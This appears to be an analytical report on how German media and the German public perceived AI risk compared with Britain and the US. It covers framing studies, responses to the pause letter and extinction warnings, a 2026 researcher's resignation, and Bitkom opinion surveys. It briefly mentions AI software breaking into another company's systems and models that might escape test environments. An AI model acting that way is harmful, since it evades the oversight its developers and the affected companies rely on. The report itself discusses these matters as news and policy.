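| Calls for rules and public responsibility | 301 | 4.4% |
| An apocalyptic future | 277 | 4.0% |
| Economic harm, such as job losses | 202 | 3.0% |
| Other | 93 | 1.4% |

The percentages in the researchers' text differ from these by up to three points. The researchers also call ethics the rarest frame, although calls for rules were rarer by their own counts.

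Across the four countries, slightly more than half of all frames were favourable to AI. Present or practical problems (concrete harm, ethics, calls for rules and economic harm) made up about a quarter, six times the share of frames about an apocalyptic future. German papers showed the same order of priorities, so that order does not make Germany exceptional.

Journalists writing in their own voice supplied 175 of the 277 apocalyptic frames. Business speakers supplied 21 apocalyptic frames and 144 euphoric ones. Speakers from civil society were much gloomier, and 44 percent of their "boon and bane" frames were apocalyptic. Company representatives in these newspapers mostly advertised with optimism, which does not fit the suspicion that companies use doom to advertise their products. However, the sample ends two weeks before ChatGPT appeared and months before the heads of AI companies signed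 the extinction statement.

Zai and colleagues did not publish results by country. They expected German papers to give politicians more of a voice than papers in the other three countries did, because parties dominate German public debate, but their pooled figures can't confirm this. The figures also don't show whether Süddeutsche Zeitung and BILD wrote more about privacy, or less about extinction, than The Guardian and The Sun.

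A larger study appears at first to provide that comparison. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 42,853 articles from national news outlets in 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify and categorise negative effects of AI, and found them in 16,312 articles. Existential risks, which here include extinction, loss of control and AI that acts against human interests, appeared in 9.0 percent of these articles in Europe and 7.2 percent worldwide. Europe and the Middle East had the highest figures, ahead of North America.

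The European figure provides almost no information about Germany, because the researchers collected only articles in English. The sample excludes anything that Süddeutsche Zeitung, BILD or regional papers printed in German. The figure describes English-language outlets in Europe, and a German who reads only German newspapers may never have seen any of the articles behind it.

Even for the English-language press, the difference between regions is uncertain. The researchers kept a category if the model found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders had identified, so the model may have missed a fair number. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. A region's figure could also be higher simply because its sample contained more right-leaning outlets. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 percent of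 articles about negative effects, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets.

The study is more useful for showing how rarely articles mentioned extinction. The worldwide figure of 7.2 percent amounts to about 1,180 articles, or just under 3 percent of all those analysed. Economic harm appeared in 25 percent of the articles about negative effects, violations of privacy in 14 percent and discrimination in 13 percent. Journalists writing in English wrote more often about jobs and privacy than about extinction, so the same pattern in a German paper would not be distinctively German.

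### After the chatbot boom

Lüders and colleagues stopped collecting articles in April 2024 and Allaham and colleagues in October 2024. Their figures therefore cannot show how journalists reacted to the resignations and public appeals of autumn 2026, or whether the share of risks kept growing once chatbots became ordinary tools.

An earlier example is the cover of Der Spiegel's tenth issue of 2026, which read "Tödliche Intelligenz" ("deadly intelligence"). HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, published a critical commentary that placed the cover in a long history of fear of powerful tools, from mechanical looms to the atomic bomb. The institute asked whether the subject was really lethal, autonomous super-AI or how society can use AI responsibly.

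The cover shows that a leading German magazine was willing to use the most extreme fear about AI to sell an issue, and the criticism shows how an institute could object by appealing to responsibility. However, one cover can't establish a trend, and magazine covers are more dramatic than most of the pages inside. A regular count of articles would be better evidence. MeMo:KI's *Media analysis* describes a project of this kind, which began in 2021 and each month examined articles about AI from 34 of Germany's widest-reaching print and online outlets. To be useful here, such a count would have to separate superintelligence from other visions of the distant future, and warnings from utopias.

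### Whether readers took up the same themes

Newspapers can make a subject salient, meaning that people think of it without a prompt. Most surveys can't measure salience because the interviewer mentions the subject first. In *Ever Heard of Ethical AI?*, Kieslich and colleagues avoided this problem by asking an open question about which AI-related issues had recently concerned people most. Respondents could type up to three answers or none. The polling institute Forsa put the question to 14,988 adults with internet access in 15 surveys between May 2020 and April 2021, and coders sorted the answers into 49 categories.

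Slightly more than half of the respondents said that no AI issue had concerned them, and 6,221 people, or 42 percent, named at least one. Of these, 66 percent named an application, such as self-driving cars, medical AI or smart homes. Only 15 percent (943 people, or about 6 percent of all respondents) named an ethical issue, such as surveillance or manipulation.

Worries about work fell into a separate category of other issues, which 1,274 people mentioned. Some respondents named both kinds of issue, so at most 13 percent of all respondents had work, ethics, surveillance or a similar social issue in mind. If newspaper coverage led Germans to think of AI mainly in terms of privacy and jobs, it had influenced few of them in this way by 2021.

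The coding somewhat understates the figure for ethics. Each answer received one code, so someone who wrote only "autonomous driving" counted under applications, even if they were thinking about whom a car should save in an accident. An answer such as "ethical problems with autonomous driving" counted as ethics. But it is unlikely that most people who named self-driving cars, medicine or smart homes were thinking of moral problems without mentioning them.

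Kieslich and colleagues see a close match between the public's answers and press coverage. Newspapers emphasised products and economic benefits, and the public thought about applications that industry was promoting. They also suggest that ethics received less attention because Germany had not had a major AI scandal. In Britain, by contrast, students had successfully protested against an algorithm that graded their exams.

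The match is weaker for individual topics. Nearly a third of the people who named an issue mentioned autonomous driving or mobility, but mobility made up only 3.1 percent of the coverage in the MeMo:KI count. Investment, business events and company strategy took up far more space in the papers, but they were not what people mainly had in mind. Readers may remember a driverless car more easily than a report on venture capital, and many had probably encountered driver assistance in a car, an advertisement or a television programme.

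The survey also did not establish which newspapers the respondents read, so it is unclear whether readers followed the press, editors chose subjects that already interested readers, or both followed the industry's advertising. A stronger test would be to interview the same people several times and compare changes in their answers with what they had read in between. The clearest result about individuals is that people with more education or more interest in AI were more likely to name an AI issue. Among those who named one, education and income barely helped to predict whether it was an ethical issue.

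People who named an ethical issue agreed more strongly that they would avoid AI, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, interest and other differences. They were also slightly more willing to speak about AI in public. More press coverage of ethics might therefore make people more reluctant to use AI, although people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to think of its ethical problems.

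The most common ethical answers concerned control, meaning whether people can control AI or need to do so, and surveillance came second. This also casts doubt on the idea that Germans worried most about data protection. Some respondents who mentioned control probably meant regulation, and others may have meant machines that escape human command. In an earlier survey that Kieslich and colleagues cite, Germans asked directly about several ethical risks also regarded loss of control as one of the major ones. Respondents expressed these concerns roughly two to three years before the pause letter, when German newspapers' coverage of AI was mostly about business.

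## How extinction warnings were received in Germany, Britain and the United States

Some Germans had mentioned worries about controlling AI in surveys before the pause letter of March 2023 made such worries international news. German researchers mostly reacted to the letter with scepticism, as did many Americans. The three countries differed more in what their governments did next. Britain held a summit on AI safety, while German politicians concentrated on European law. When a new wave of warnings began in September 2026, German media reported the warnings within hours, and German experts took them more seriously than in 2023.

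### The pause letter, March 2023

Some of the first German reports were dramatic. *Offener Brief von Tech-Größen*, a news report on the letter, opened with the signatories' question of whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation. All About Industries, an English-language site with German trade news, asked whether this was the birth of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Deutsche Welle, Germany's broadcaster for audiences abroad, was calmer. It quoted Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, who accused the signatories of creating hype, wanted more transparency and saw no need to "pull the handbrake".

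Urs Gasser, who studies technology regulation at the Technical University of Munich, gave a more careful answer in an interview published by TUM (2023) on 3 April. He accepted one of the letter's main premises, that probably nobody knows how to train extremely powerful systems so that they are always reliable, honest and harmless. But he thought a pause would not help, because nobody could enforce it worldwide or put the necessary rules in place within six months. He preferred developing the technology and its safeguards together, step by step. He also thought talk of AGI distracted from products already entering the market.

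Gasser was right about enforcement. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, had not expected companies to stop, and six months later he told The Guardian (2023) that they had not done so because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". But Gasser's own proposal works only if safeguards can keep up with the technology, and the signatories feared they could not.

Other Germans were dismissive. Georg Rehm, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), called the letter hype on an international mailing list on 30 March. An essay in UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, from the Karlsruhe University of Arts and Design, mocked the "doomsday mood" and pointed out that the world had other planetary crises. For the digital rights website netzpolitik.org, Esther Menhard interviewed the philosopher Émile Torres about longtermism, the view that improving the far future is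 a key moral priority. Torres considers it dangerous. Menhard noted that Elon Musk advised the Future of Life Institute and funded organisations that fight a supposed threat from AI.

Holger Hoos, a computer scientist in Aachen, signed the pause letter and later the extinction statement. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said that researchers should use the pause to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules would reduce the risks. The foundation based its headline on his wish for European investment, so people who only skimmed the piece might have missed his support for a pause. LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that publishes data for training AI, went further in calling for investment. Within days of the letter, it started a petition for a large, publicly funded computing centre where researchers could develop open models and study their safety.

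German politicians had little interest in a pause. In April the digital minister, Volker Wissing of the liberal Free Democrats, said a halt of several months was the wrong approach and demanded quick European regulation. The British government also had little interest at first. Its plans for AI, published in the week the letter became news, promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation", DW reported.

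American journalists raised the idea of extinction at the White House. *Time* magazine published an essay in which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that everyone on Earth would die if companies built a superintelligence under present conditions. The next day, a Fox News reporter asked President Biden's press secretary about it. When another reporter asked Biden in April whether AI was dangerous, he said that it could be, but that this remained to be seen.

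American researchers also supplied much of the criticism. Coulter (2023) reported for Reuters that four AI experts objected to the letter, which cited their work. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, who had led AI ethics research at Google, thought the letter neglected harms that people were already suffering. Germans who made this objection in spring 2023 were joining an American dispute rather than expressing a specifically German attitude.

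### The Senate hearing and the extinction statement, May 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an earlier remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. Germans are often said to think of work when they hear warnings about extinction, and evidently an American politician could do the same. The Bundestag's digital committee held a public hearing on generative AI on 24 May.

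The extinction statement appeared on 30 May, and the Center for AI Safety presented its signatories as a historic coalition. Some American media reported it seriously. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) opens by calling it a "dire warning" that AI models could take control over humans or destroy the world. *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its next cover. *Der Spiegel*'s "deadly intelligence" cover came almost three years later, but two covers are too few to measure a difference between countries.

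Other Americans treated the statement as advertising. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, published in The Atlantic, Wong (2023) called the signatories "merchants of artificial intelligence". He noted that executives had just spent several weeks asking politicians, including in Congress, for limited regulation. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, critics listed exploited workers, stolen data and the energy used by computers as the harms that deserved attention, as a German privacy campaigner might have.

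In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded quickly to the statement, having met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it appeared. He said that such reports would worry people and that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. In June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. The government also chose Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead a new expert team on advanced models. In an April essay in the Financial Times, Hogarth had called for slowing the race to what he called "God-like AI".

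British journalists could still be sceptical about the size of the risk. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* compared the estimates of AI experts with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. The typical expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. By publishing such a comparison, a newspaper treats extinction as a question that people can try to answer with evidence, whatever it concludes about the probability.

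German policymakers had a different timetable. The European Parliament adopted its position on the EU AI Act two weeks after the extinction statement, and member states' governments then had to negotiate with it. In September 2023 the Humboldt professors for AI, a group that includes some signatories of the extinction statement, met in Aachen to advise the German government. Those present unanimously approved the Humboldt Foundation's *Seven Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, the first of which is that the government should take a broad view of AI research when it awards funding.

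### From Bletchley Park to a press briefing in Germany

The British summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week earlier, Sunak had repeated the extinction statement in a speech and said that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, people could lose control of AI completely. At the summit, 28 countries, including Germany, the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, "even catastrophic", harm. Chancellor Olaf Scholz did not attend. Despite signing the declaration, his government later that month opposed binding duties for the large models that such warnings were mainly about.

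The participants then commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, and the German government appointed Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, as its representative among the 96 experts, according to idw's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris*.

A month after the Bletchley summit, Science Media Center Germany invited journalists to a discussion of superintelligence. Its moderator, Bastian Zimmermann, recalled the objection that the open letters had distracted from present harms, but he thought the debate had moved on enough for people to discuss superintelligence without facing that criticism. The transcript, *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), shows four researchers who agreed that AGI did not yet exist but disagreed about almost everything else.

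Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist in Tübingen, was the most suspicious. She said that OpenAI imagined a malicious superintelligence and then supplied the tools for dealing with it, which she called "a super marketing gag". She also disliked the aim of making AI follow "human values", because people disagree about values and right-wing populists have human values too. She wanted to ask who benefits from an application and whom it harms. This is a good question to put to a company, but it doesn't replace the technical work, because even a society that has agreed on its values still needs a way to make a powerful system follow them.

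Hoos took the opposite view, saying that research that aims to create AGI "should be banned. Full stop", because society was not remotely ready to handle it responsibly. He agreed with Heesen that OpenAI was making little effort to include a wide range of values. He also thought part of the danger already existed, because ChatGPT's fluent language led people to credit it with abilities it did not have. His example was its very limited ability to reason, a fair description of chatbots in 2023 but no longer in 2026.

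Kristian Kersting, who leads machine learning research at the Technical University of Darmstadt, did not expect AGI in the foreseeable future and joked that ChatGPT still couldn't blow out a birthday candle. But he saw no point in building AGI and doubted that German law allowed it, because the country bans human cloning and he saw no moral difference between copying a person in cells and in circuits. The legal argument is weak because the ban applies to embryos. Although Kersting thought AGI was remote, he opposed building it nearly as strongly as Hoos did.

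Marcus Liwicki, who works in Sweden, described how companies train chatbots with human feedback and hope to eventually automate this work. He said that an AI might drift from human values once people no longer took part, though he thought this was still rather far-fetched.

A journalist who followed the briefing could therefore have quoted the panel accurately in an article about a marketing trick or in one about a professor who wanted to ban AGI research. The political monthly Blätter made a similar choice in 2024 when it reprinted an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. The letter listed risks from inequality to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The title of the reprint, *Die Risiken von KI reichen von der Verschärfung bestehender Ungleichheiten* (2024), quotes the list from inequality through misinformation to loss of control, but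 ends just before the mention of extinction.

### The superintelligence statement, October 2025

The call to prohibit superintelligence had an unusual mix of supporters. The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatures on the first day. German editors could easily pick up the story because one of the agencies that reported it, AFP, supplies them with news in German. Celebrity signatures can bring such a statement to people who never read about technology, but they also encourage articles about Prince Harry that barely explain the argument.

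The small Munich outlet acTVism offered a longer explanation in German that month, in an interview with Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone. The interview was less sensational than its title. Soares said that ChatGPT was not going to wake up the next day and kill people, but that the leading laboratories had been aiming for far more capable systems from the start and regarded chatbots as a step on the way. Hardly any outlet of that size can make a subject part of national politics on its own.

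According to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*, the major powers still considered the AI race essential for their security and technological progress. Four weeks after the statement, Germany and France asked for the delay to parts of the EU AI Act. The Trump administration had already turned away from safety policy. In Britain, ministers were also hesitant, but by December more than 100 members of Parliament had joined a call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, had spent months approaching them one by one.

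The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the Free Democrats (by then out of government and parliament), openly opposed importing the debate. Its *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* argues that billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried had paid for much of the research on extinction and so influenced politics. The foundation wants to know who advises politicians, and it warns against letting an Anglo-American debate enter Europe unnoticed. It has a good case for disclosure, since donors do affect which questions researchers study. But it also cites the absence so far of a dangerous superintelligence as a reason for the backlash against such warnings, and this is poor evidence about a danger that those giving the warnings expected later.

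### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced on X on Tuesday, 8 September 2026, that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives expressed this fear in private but toned it down for the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that it was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, confirmed the same evening that he and his colleagues held this belief.

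Coxon also rejected the suspicion that he had a commercial motive, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested and so had nothing to gain from raising its value. This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as advertising, although it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. A commercial motive is harder to rule out for Hubinger, since he kept his job.

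The warning spread exceptionally fast on X, where the post had 115 million views within a day and more than 150 million by 10 September. These figures count views worldwide rather than individual readers, so they don't show how many Germans saw it there.

German news sites covered the warning quickly. At 9:34 on Wednesday morning, the news channel n-tv published *Anthropic-Mitarbeiter tritt mit drastischer Warnung vor KI zurück* (2026) on its website, a short item on the "drastic warning". That afternoon it published a longer article with a quote from Hubinger as its headline, *Wir glauben wirklich, dass KI alle Menschen töten könnte* (2026) ("We really believe that AI could kill all humans"). The editors called his post an *Eingeständnis* (admission). People admit to things they would rather hide, so the word suggests that he was sincere, which is almost the opposite of Heesen's "marketing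 gag".

Euronews' *Spiel mit unserem Leben* (2026) also appeared in German that Wednesday. Its title, "Gambling with our lives", is close to what Coxon had written about OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had accused the companies of acting recklessly, but in the headline of RTL's *Anthropic-Forscher tritt zurück* (2026), AI itself gambles with people's lives and "can hack anything". This shift in blame matters in a country whose Ethics Council insists that responsibility belongs to the people who build and use AI, and it makes the story sound more like science fiction than it was.

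The RTL article has the same introduction, word for word, as the n-tv article published less than an hour earlier, and both outlets belong to the same company. Anyone counting German articles about Coxon would have to decide whether to treat these as one report or two. On 15 September, n-tv's *Ich glaube aufrichtig, dass KI das Potenzial hat, uns alle zu töten* (2026) reported another insider's warning, this time from a former Google DeepMind employee, so the channel's interest lasted at least a week.

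American coverage was larger and more varied. In an interview with CBS News (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill*, 2026), Coxon compared the development of AI with science fiction films such as *Terminator*. Editors who use that comparison to ridicule such fears could now quote an insider who made it seriously. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026) asked why this warning had spread so widely when many earlier ones had not. His colleague Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon left readers anxious without telling them what to do.

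Some Americans were as unimpressed as the Karlsruhe essayist had been in 2023. Coxon had called AI the most dangerous human activity, and Gizmodo's *The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All* responded by citing greenhouse gases and a war involving a major nuclear power. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. He was angry about what it would mean if Anthropic's staff were sincere, because a company that keeps building a product it believes may kill everyone has more to explain than one that exaggerates to attract investors.

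In Britain, Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* covered Coxon's warning, Hubinger's estimate and similar concerns from Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. Novara, a left-wing outlet usually hostile to large technology companies, still reported the danger as more than a sales pitch. One article does not represent the British press, so it cannot show that Britain reacted more strongly than Germany.

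### What German experts said in September 2026

For its 14 September comments on Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace, the Science Media Center asked nine researchers, including computer scientists, two legal scholars and Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist known for opposing experiments that make viruses more dangerous. According to the center's summary, Hagendorff and colleagues considered the risks of AI real but almost impossible to quantify. They thought Amodei's proposals sensible in principle, but wanted them worked out in detail, checked and connected with existing regulation.

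Amodei suggested certificates for dangerous abilities. If a model could break out of a normal test environment, its developer would need a certificate that it was very unlikely to do so. This would be hard to certify, because an inspector would have to predict how the model behaves in situations that nobody has tested. Hagendorff warned that technical progress was already faster than safety tests.

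The December 2023 panel discussed whether superintelligence was a fantasy with a commercial purpose, while the 2026 comments were about how to supervise systems that had just attacked another company. Some of the difference arose because the center asked about a specific plan, not AGI in general. Only Hoos and Kersting took part both times, so the comparison is weak evidence that individual researchers changed their minds, but good evidence that a journalist looking for German expertise would have received a different impression.

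Other parts of the German media also took the warning beyond the technology pages. Süddeutsche Zeitung's briefing on digital policy commissioned a YouGov survey, whose interviews began three days after Coxon's post. According to *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), an article from the Protestant news agency epd on a church website, 64 percent of eligible voters supported a pause in AI development under certain conditions. But the older reaction had not disappeared, since Fersen complained in the October commentary that Germans mistake warnings for advertising.

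Politicians in Berlin were slower to change. Chancellor Friedrich Merz's speech at the digital summit, eight weeks after the resignation, was much less in line with Coxon's warning than Sunak's 2023 speech had been with the extinction statement.

### Why German reactions differed

One explanation is that Germany has no leading AI company. The United States has OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. This affects what journalists can find out. At the 2023 briefing, Zimmermann asked Kersting about Q*, a rumoured OpenAI algorithm that was supposedly a step towards AGI. Kersting refused to discuss it because nobody outside the company knew more than its name. Zimmermann replied that it was still relevant for journalists. In 2026 Axios could interview Coxon within a day, while German editors presented him as one of several "US insiders".

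A lack of local AI companies helps explain why Germans hear extinction warnings as foreign news, but it doesn't explain what governments do. The United States has most of the leading companies, yet its government moved away from safety policy in 2025. Politicians can also become more protective of AI companies when they are local, as German politicians were of Aleph Alpha in 2023.

The focus on EU law better explains the political difference in 2023. When the pause letter appeared, the EU had been working on its AI Act for two years, and a German minister who wanted to respond could point to it. Britain had left the EU and had no comparable law, so Sunak was free to choose his subject and needed one on which Britain could lead. The German researchers' answers also fit this explanation. In 2023 Hoos wanted to use the pause to work out rules, and in 2026 the experts asked that any new scheme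 use existing regulators.

Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in the middle of the negotiations, so working on a law did not force Germans to ignore extinction. The law also covered more than the public debate did, and its duties on large-scale risks, including loss of control, have applied since August 2025. By then, Britain had talked much more about such risks but had not passed a law with similar duties.

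Distrust of Silicon Valley is a poor explanation for any difference in how Germans reacted, because Americans expressed it just as sharply. German examples include Heesen's remark and the Naumann Foundation's list of donors. The Atlantic called the extinction statement brilliant public relations, and netzpolitik.org turned to an American philosopher for its criticism of longtermism. Germans may have expressed distrust more often, but a few quotations from each country can't show this. Testing it would require counting the German, British and American articles that expressed distrust during the same weeks, using the same rules.

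A more convincing reason is that few German organisations argue the case for extinction risk. ControlAI's work in the British Parliament required staff who could meet one politician after another, and Hogarth could lead the British team because he already knew the field and had written about it. Germany has KIRA and PauseAI's local campaigners, but both are small. The same few academics also appear repeatedly. Hoos spoke at the Science Media Center's briefing in 2023 and, with Hagendorff, at Science Media Center Germany's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025). Kersting and Jonas Geiping, a safety researcher in Tübingen, were on the panel of Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026), two weeks before Coxon resigned. All four were among the nine who commented in September.

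Such a small circle could be a result of low public interest as well as a cause of it, because donors and universities seldom fund work that few people ask for. The Coxon case also shows that news coverage doesn't depend on local organisations, since a single post from California reached German news sites overnight. Organisations probably matter more afterwards, when someone has to follow up a week of headlines with a parliamentary question or a draft law.

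The gap in news coverage had become small by late 2026, at least for a story as dramatic as Coxon's. Expert comment had also moved closer to the British and American debate, helped by incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, that people could examine without believing any forecast. Business followed in November, when Bitkom's president made safety a priority. The German government had signed the Bletchley declaration and sent an expert to the international safety report, but it still spoke about AI mainly as a race that Germany was losing.

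## How many Germans fear a catastrophe from AI

In the Bitkom survey, 49 percent of people aged 16 and over feared that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. German news sites had been carrying insiders' warnings for two months when Bitkom published it. Other answers in that survey and in Bitkom's earlier ones help show what respondents may have meant, whether the fear has grown and how it compares with other worries.

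### What people told Bitkom in November 2026

manage it's *Not-Aus für KI*, a trade magazine's version of the press release, says that respondents feared an AI acting on its own "could" (*könnte*) wipe out humanity. IT Finanzmagazin puts it almost identically. Both are paraphrases of the answers, so interviewers may have used slightly different words on the day.

If the paraphrase is close to the original wording, the word "could" made the statement easy to agree with. But the statement describes the worst possible outcome and attributes it to the AI itself, so someone who mainly fears terrorists with an AI-designed virus has no reason to agree.

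Eighty percent of respondents agreed with another statement, that AI in the wrong hands is a danger to humanity. At least 31 percent of respondents must therefore have seen a danger in misuse without saying that they feared extinction by an independent AI. More Germans apparently worry about the people who control AI than about AI that escapes control. Unions and data protection authorities also see the danger in the people who control it. Part of the gap may arise because a "danger to humanity" can be much less serious than extinction.

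Age made a large difference to the answers:

| Answer | All | 16 to 29 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | 49% | 34% | 61% |
| See AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity | 56% | 66% | 49% |
| Feel confident about AI that plans, decides and acts on its own | 47% | 58% | 34% |

If the age groups in the sample matched the population, Bitkom interviewed roughly 170 people under 30 and 270 people aged 65 or over. The gap between these two groups in fear of extinction is 27 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is almost certainly real. One in three people under 30 has this fear, and the same population shares imply that about 48 percent of people between 30 and 64 do.

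Older people also use AI much less. In Bitkom's spring survey, 30 percent of those aged 65 and over used it at least occasionally, compared with 78 percent of people aged 30 to 49 and 74 percent of those under 30. The two younger groups were also about equally confident about independent AI in November, at 57 and 58 percent. This pattern could arise because using chatbots makes people less afraid or because fearful people avoid them.

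The 56 percent who saw more opportunity than risk and the 49 percent who feared extinction add up to 105 percent, so at least 5 percent of respondents held both views. Among people aged 65 and over, the minimum is 10 percent, and the true overlap could be much larger. Someone can reasonably hold both views if they expect great medical progress and consider extinction possible but unlikely.

### A belief in 2020 and a fear in 2026

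Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) reports on an October 2020 survey of 1,004 people, 20 percent of whom said that machines would take over the world. That figure measures belief rather than fear, and the two can differ widely. In the same survey, 46 percent feared that machines would deprive people of their say over their own lives (the German word is *entmündigen*, once the legal term for declaring an adult incapable).

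A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose that everyone has a rough probability in mind for a disaster caused by machines. People say that it *will* happen if they put the chance above 50 percent, and that they *fear* it if they put the chance above 5 percent. Now imagine a population that looks like this:

| Chance of disaster that people have in mind | Share of people | "It will happen" | "I fear it" |
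|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 percent | 20% | yes | yes |
| Between 5 and 50 percent | 29% | no | yes |
| Below 5 percent | 51% | no | no |

In a single hypothetical survey, 20 percent of respondents could believe the disaster will happen while 49 percent fear it. The two actual survey results could likewise differ without any change in opinion. They also concern different disasters, since machines could rule the world without killing anyone.

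The 2020 answers on world domination also suggest that some people were expressing a mood rather than making a forecast. Among those aged 65 and over, 25 percent expected machines to take over, compared with 15 percent of those under 30. Yet older people were also more likely to think that AI would fall short of the high expectations placed on it (37 versus 22 percent), which would make a takeover less likely. General distrust of AI would explain why older people agreed more often with both statements, and it could also explain part of the age gap in 2026.

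A question that pollsters repeat in the same form is a better guide to change. Bitkom's *Drei Viertel sehen Künstliche Intelligenz als Chance* (2023) reports that the fear of losing one's say to machines fell from 46 percent in 2020 to 35 percent in February 2023. The 11-point drop is far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. Many Germans had just tried ChatGPT for the first time. Their fear of machines had recently been declining when the international warnings began with the pause letter a month later.

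More recently, however, the share worried that AI is getting too much power rose from 44 percent in spring 2025 to 49 percent in spring 2026. Chance could easily explain a difference of up to 4.4 points, so the 5-point rise is probably real but may be small. The resignations and appeals of September 2026 can't have caused it, because they came later. Fear of machines seems to have fallen before 2023 and risen again by 2026, although no single survey question covers the whole period.

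The change in Bitkom's own view is easier to document. In 2020 its then president, Achim Berg, said there was no danger of AI seizing power outside Hollywood films. He thought science fiction had too much influence on the public's picture of AI, and he recommended more education about what the technology can and can't do. In 2026 his successor, Ralf Wintergerst, treated a more extreme fear as a reason to act.

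### Whether optimism collapsed in 2026

Bitkom has asked since 2017 whether people see AI as an opportunity, but it has changed the question's wording and answer options, so the results are not one continuous series.

| Survey | Opportunity | Danger | How Bitkom asked or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 48% | – | Mainly an opportunity |
| 2018 | 62% | – | Mainly an opportunity |
| 2020 | 68% | – | Mainly an opportunity |
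| February 2023 | 73% | 24% | Opportunity or danger, in four steps |
| Spring 2025 | 74% | 23% | "Personally" an opportunity or danger, in four steps |
| Spring 2026 | 69% | 27% | Opportunity or danger |
| November 2026 | 56% | – | More an opportunity than a risk "for humanity" |

The early rise came as people were learning what AI was. According to Bitkom's *Die Menschen wollen KI* (2020), the share who had never heard or read of AI fell from 22 percent in 2017 to 5 percent in 2020. Berg concluded that better-informed people see the opportunities. His explanation fits those years but not the most recent ones. Far more Germans used AI in 2026 than in 2024, yet the share who saw an opportunity fell by 5 percentage points between the spring surveys of 2025 and 2026.

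People also held their views less firmly in 2025 than in 2023, although the overall split between opportunity and danger was almost the same. In 2023, 26 percent saw AI exclusively as an opportunity and 10 percent exclusively as a danger. In 2025, Bitkom found only 20 percent and 5 percent. More people chose one of the two answers beginning with "rather". However, the word "personally" was new in 2025 and may have encouraged milder answers.

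The most dramatic drop is the one from 69 percent in spring 2026 to 56 percent in November. A reader can check whether chance might explain it by calculating the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap between two random samples typically varies:

standard error = √(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,003 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 1,006) ≈ 0.021

This is about 2.1 percentage points. Differences of more than twice that size are rare if opinion hasn't changed, and the observed drop of 13 points is about six times that size. Weighting makes the true uncertainty somewhat greater, but not by nearly enough for chance to explain the drop.

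The calculation can't show what does explain the difference, because Bitkom had also changed the question. In spring, interviewers asked whether people saw AI "rather as an opportunity or rather as a danger", without saying for whom, so a student might have thought of help with an essay and an engineer of a faster working day. In November, the question was about humanity. Someone who finds a chatbot useful but worries about where the technology is heading could truthfully answer "opportunity" in March and "risk" in November.

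Respondents may also have changed their minds. Between the two surveys, software from OpenAI had broken into another company's systems, and several researchers had warned that AI could kill everyone. Question order is another possible cause. AI's opportunities may have seemed smaller if interviewers had already mentioned extinction and emergency off switches.

The results by age don't settle the matter. The share seeing an opportunity fell by 15 points among people under 30 and by 9 points among those aged 65 and over. If young people had mainly been thinking of their own benefits in spring, the mention of humanity would have affected them most, which fits these figures. But each group had so few respondents that the 6-point difference between the drops could easily be due to chance.

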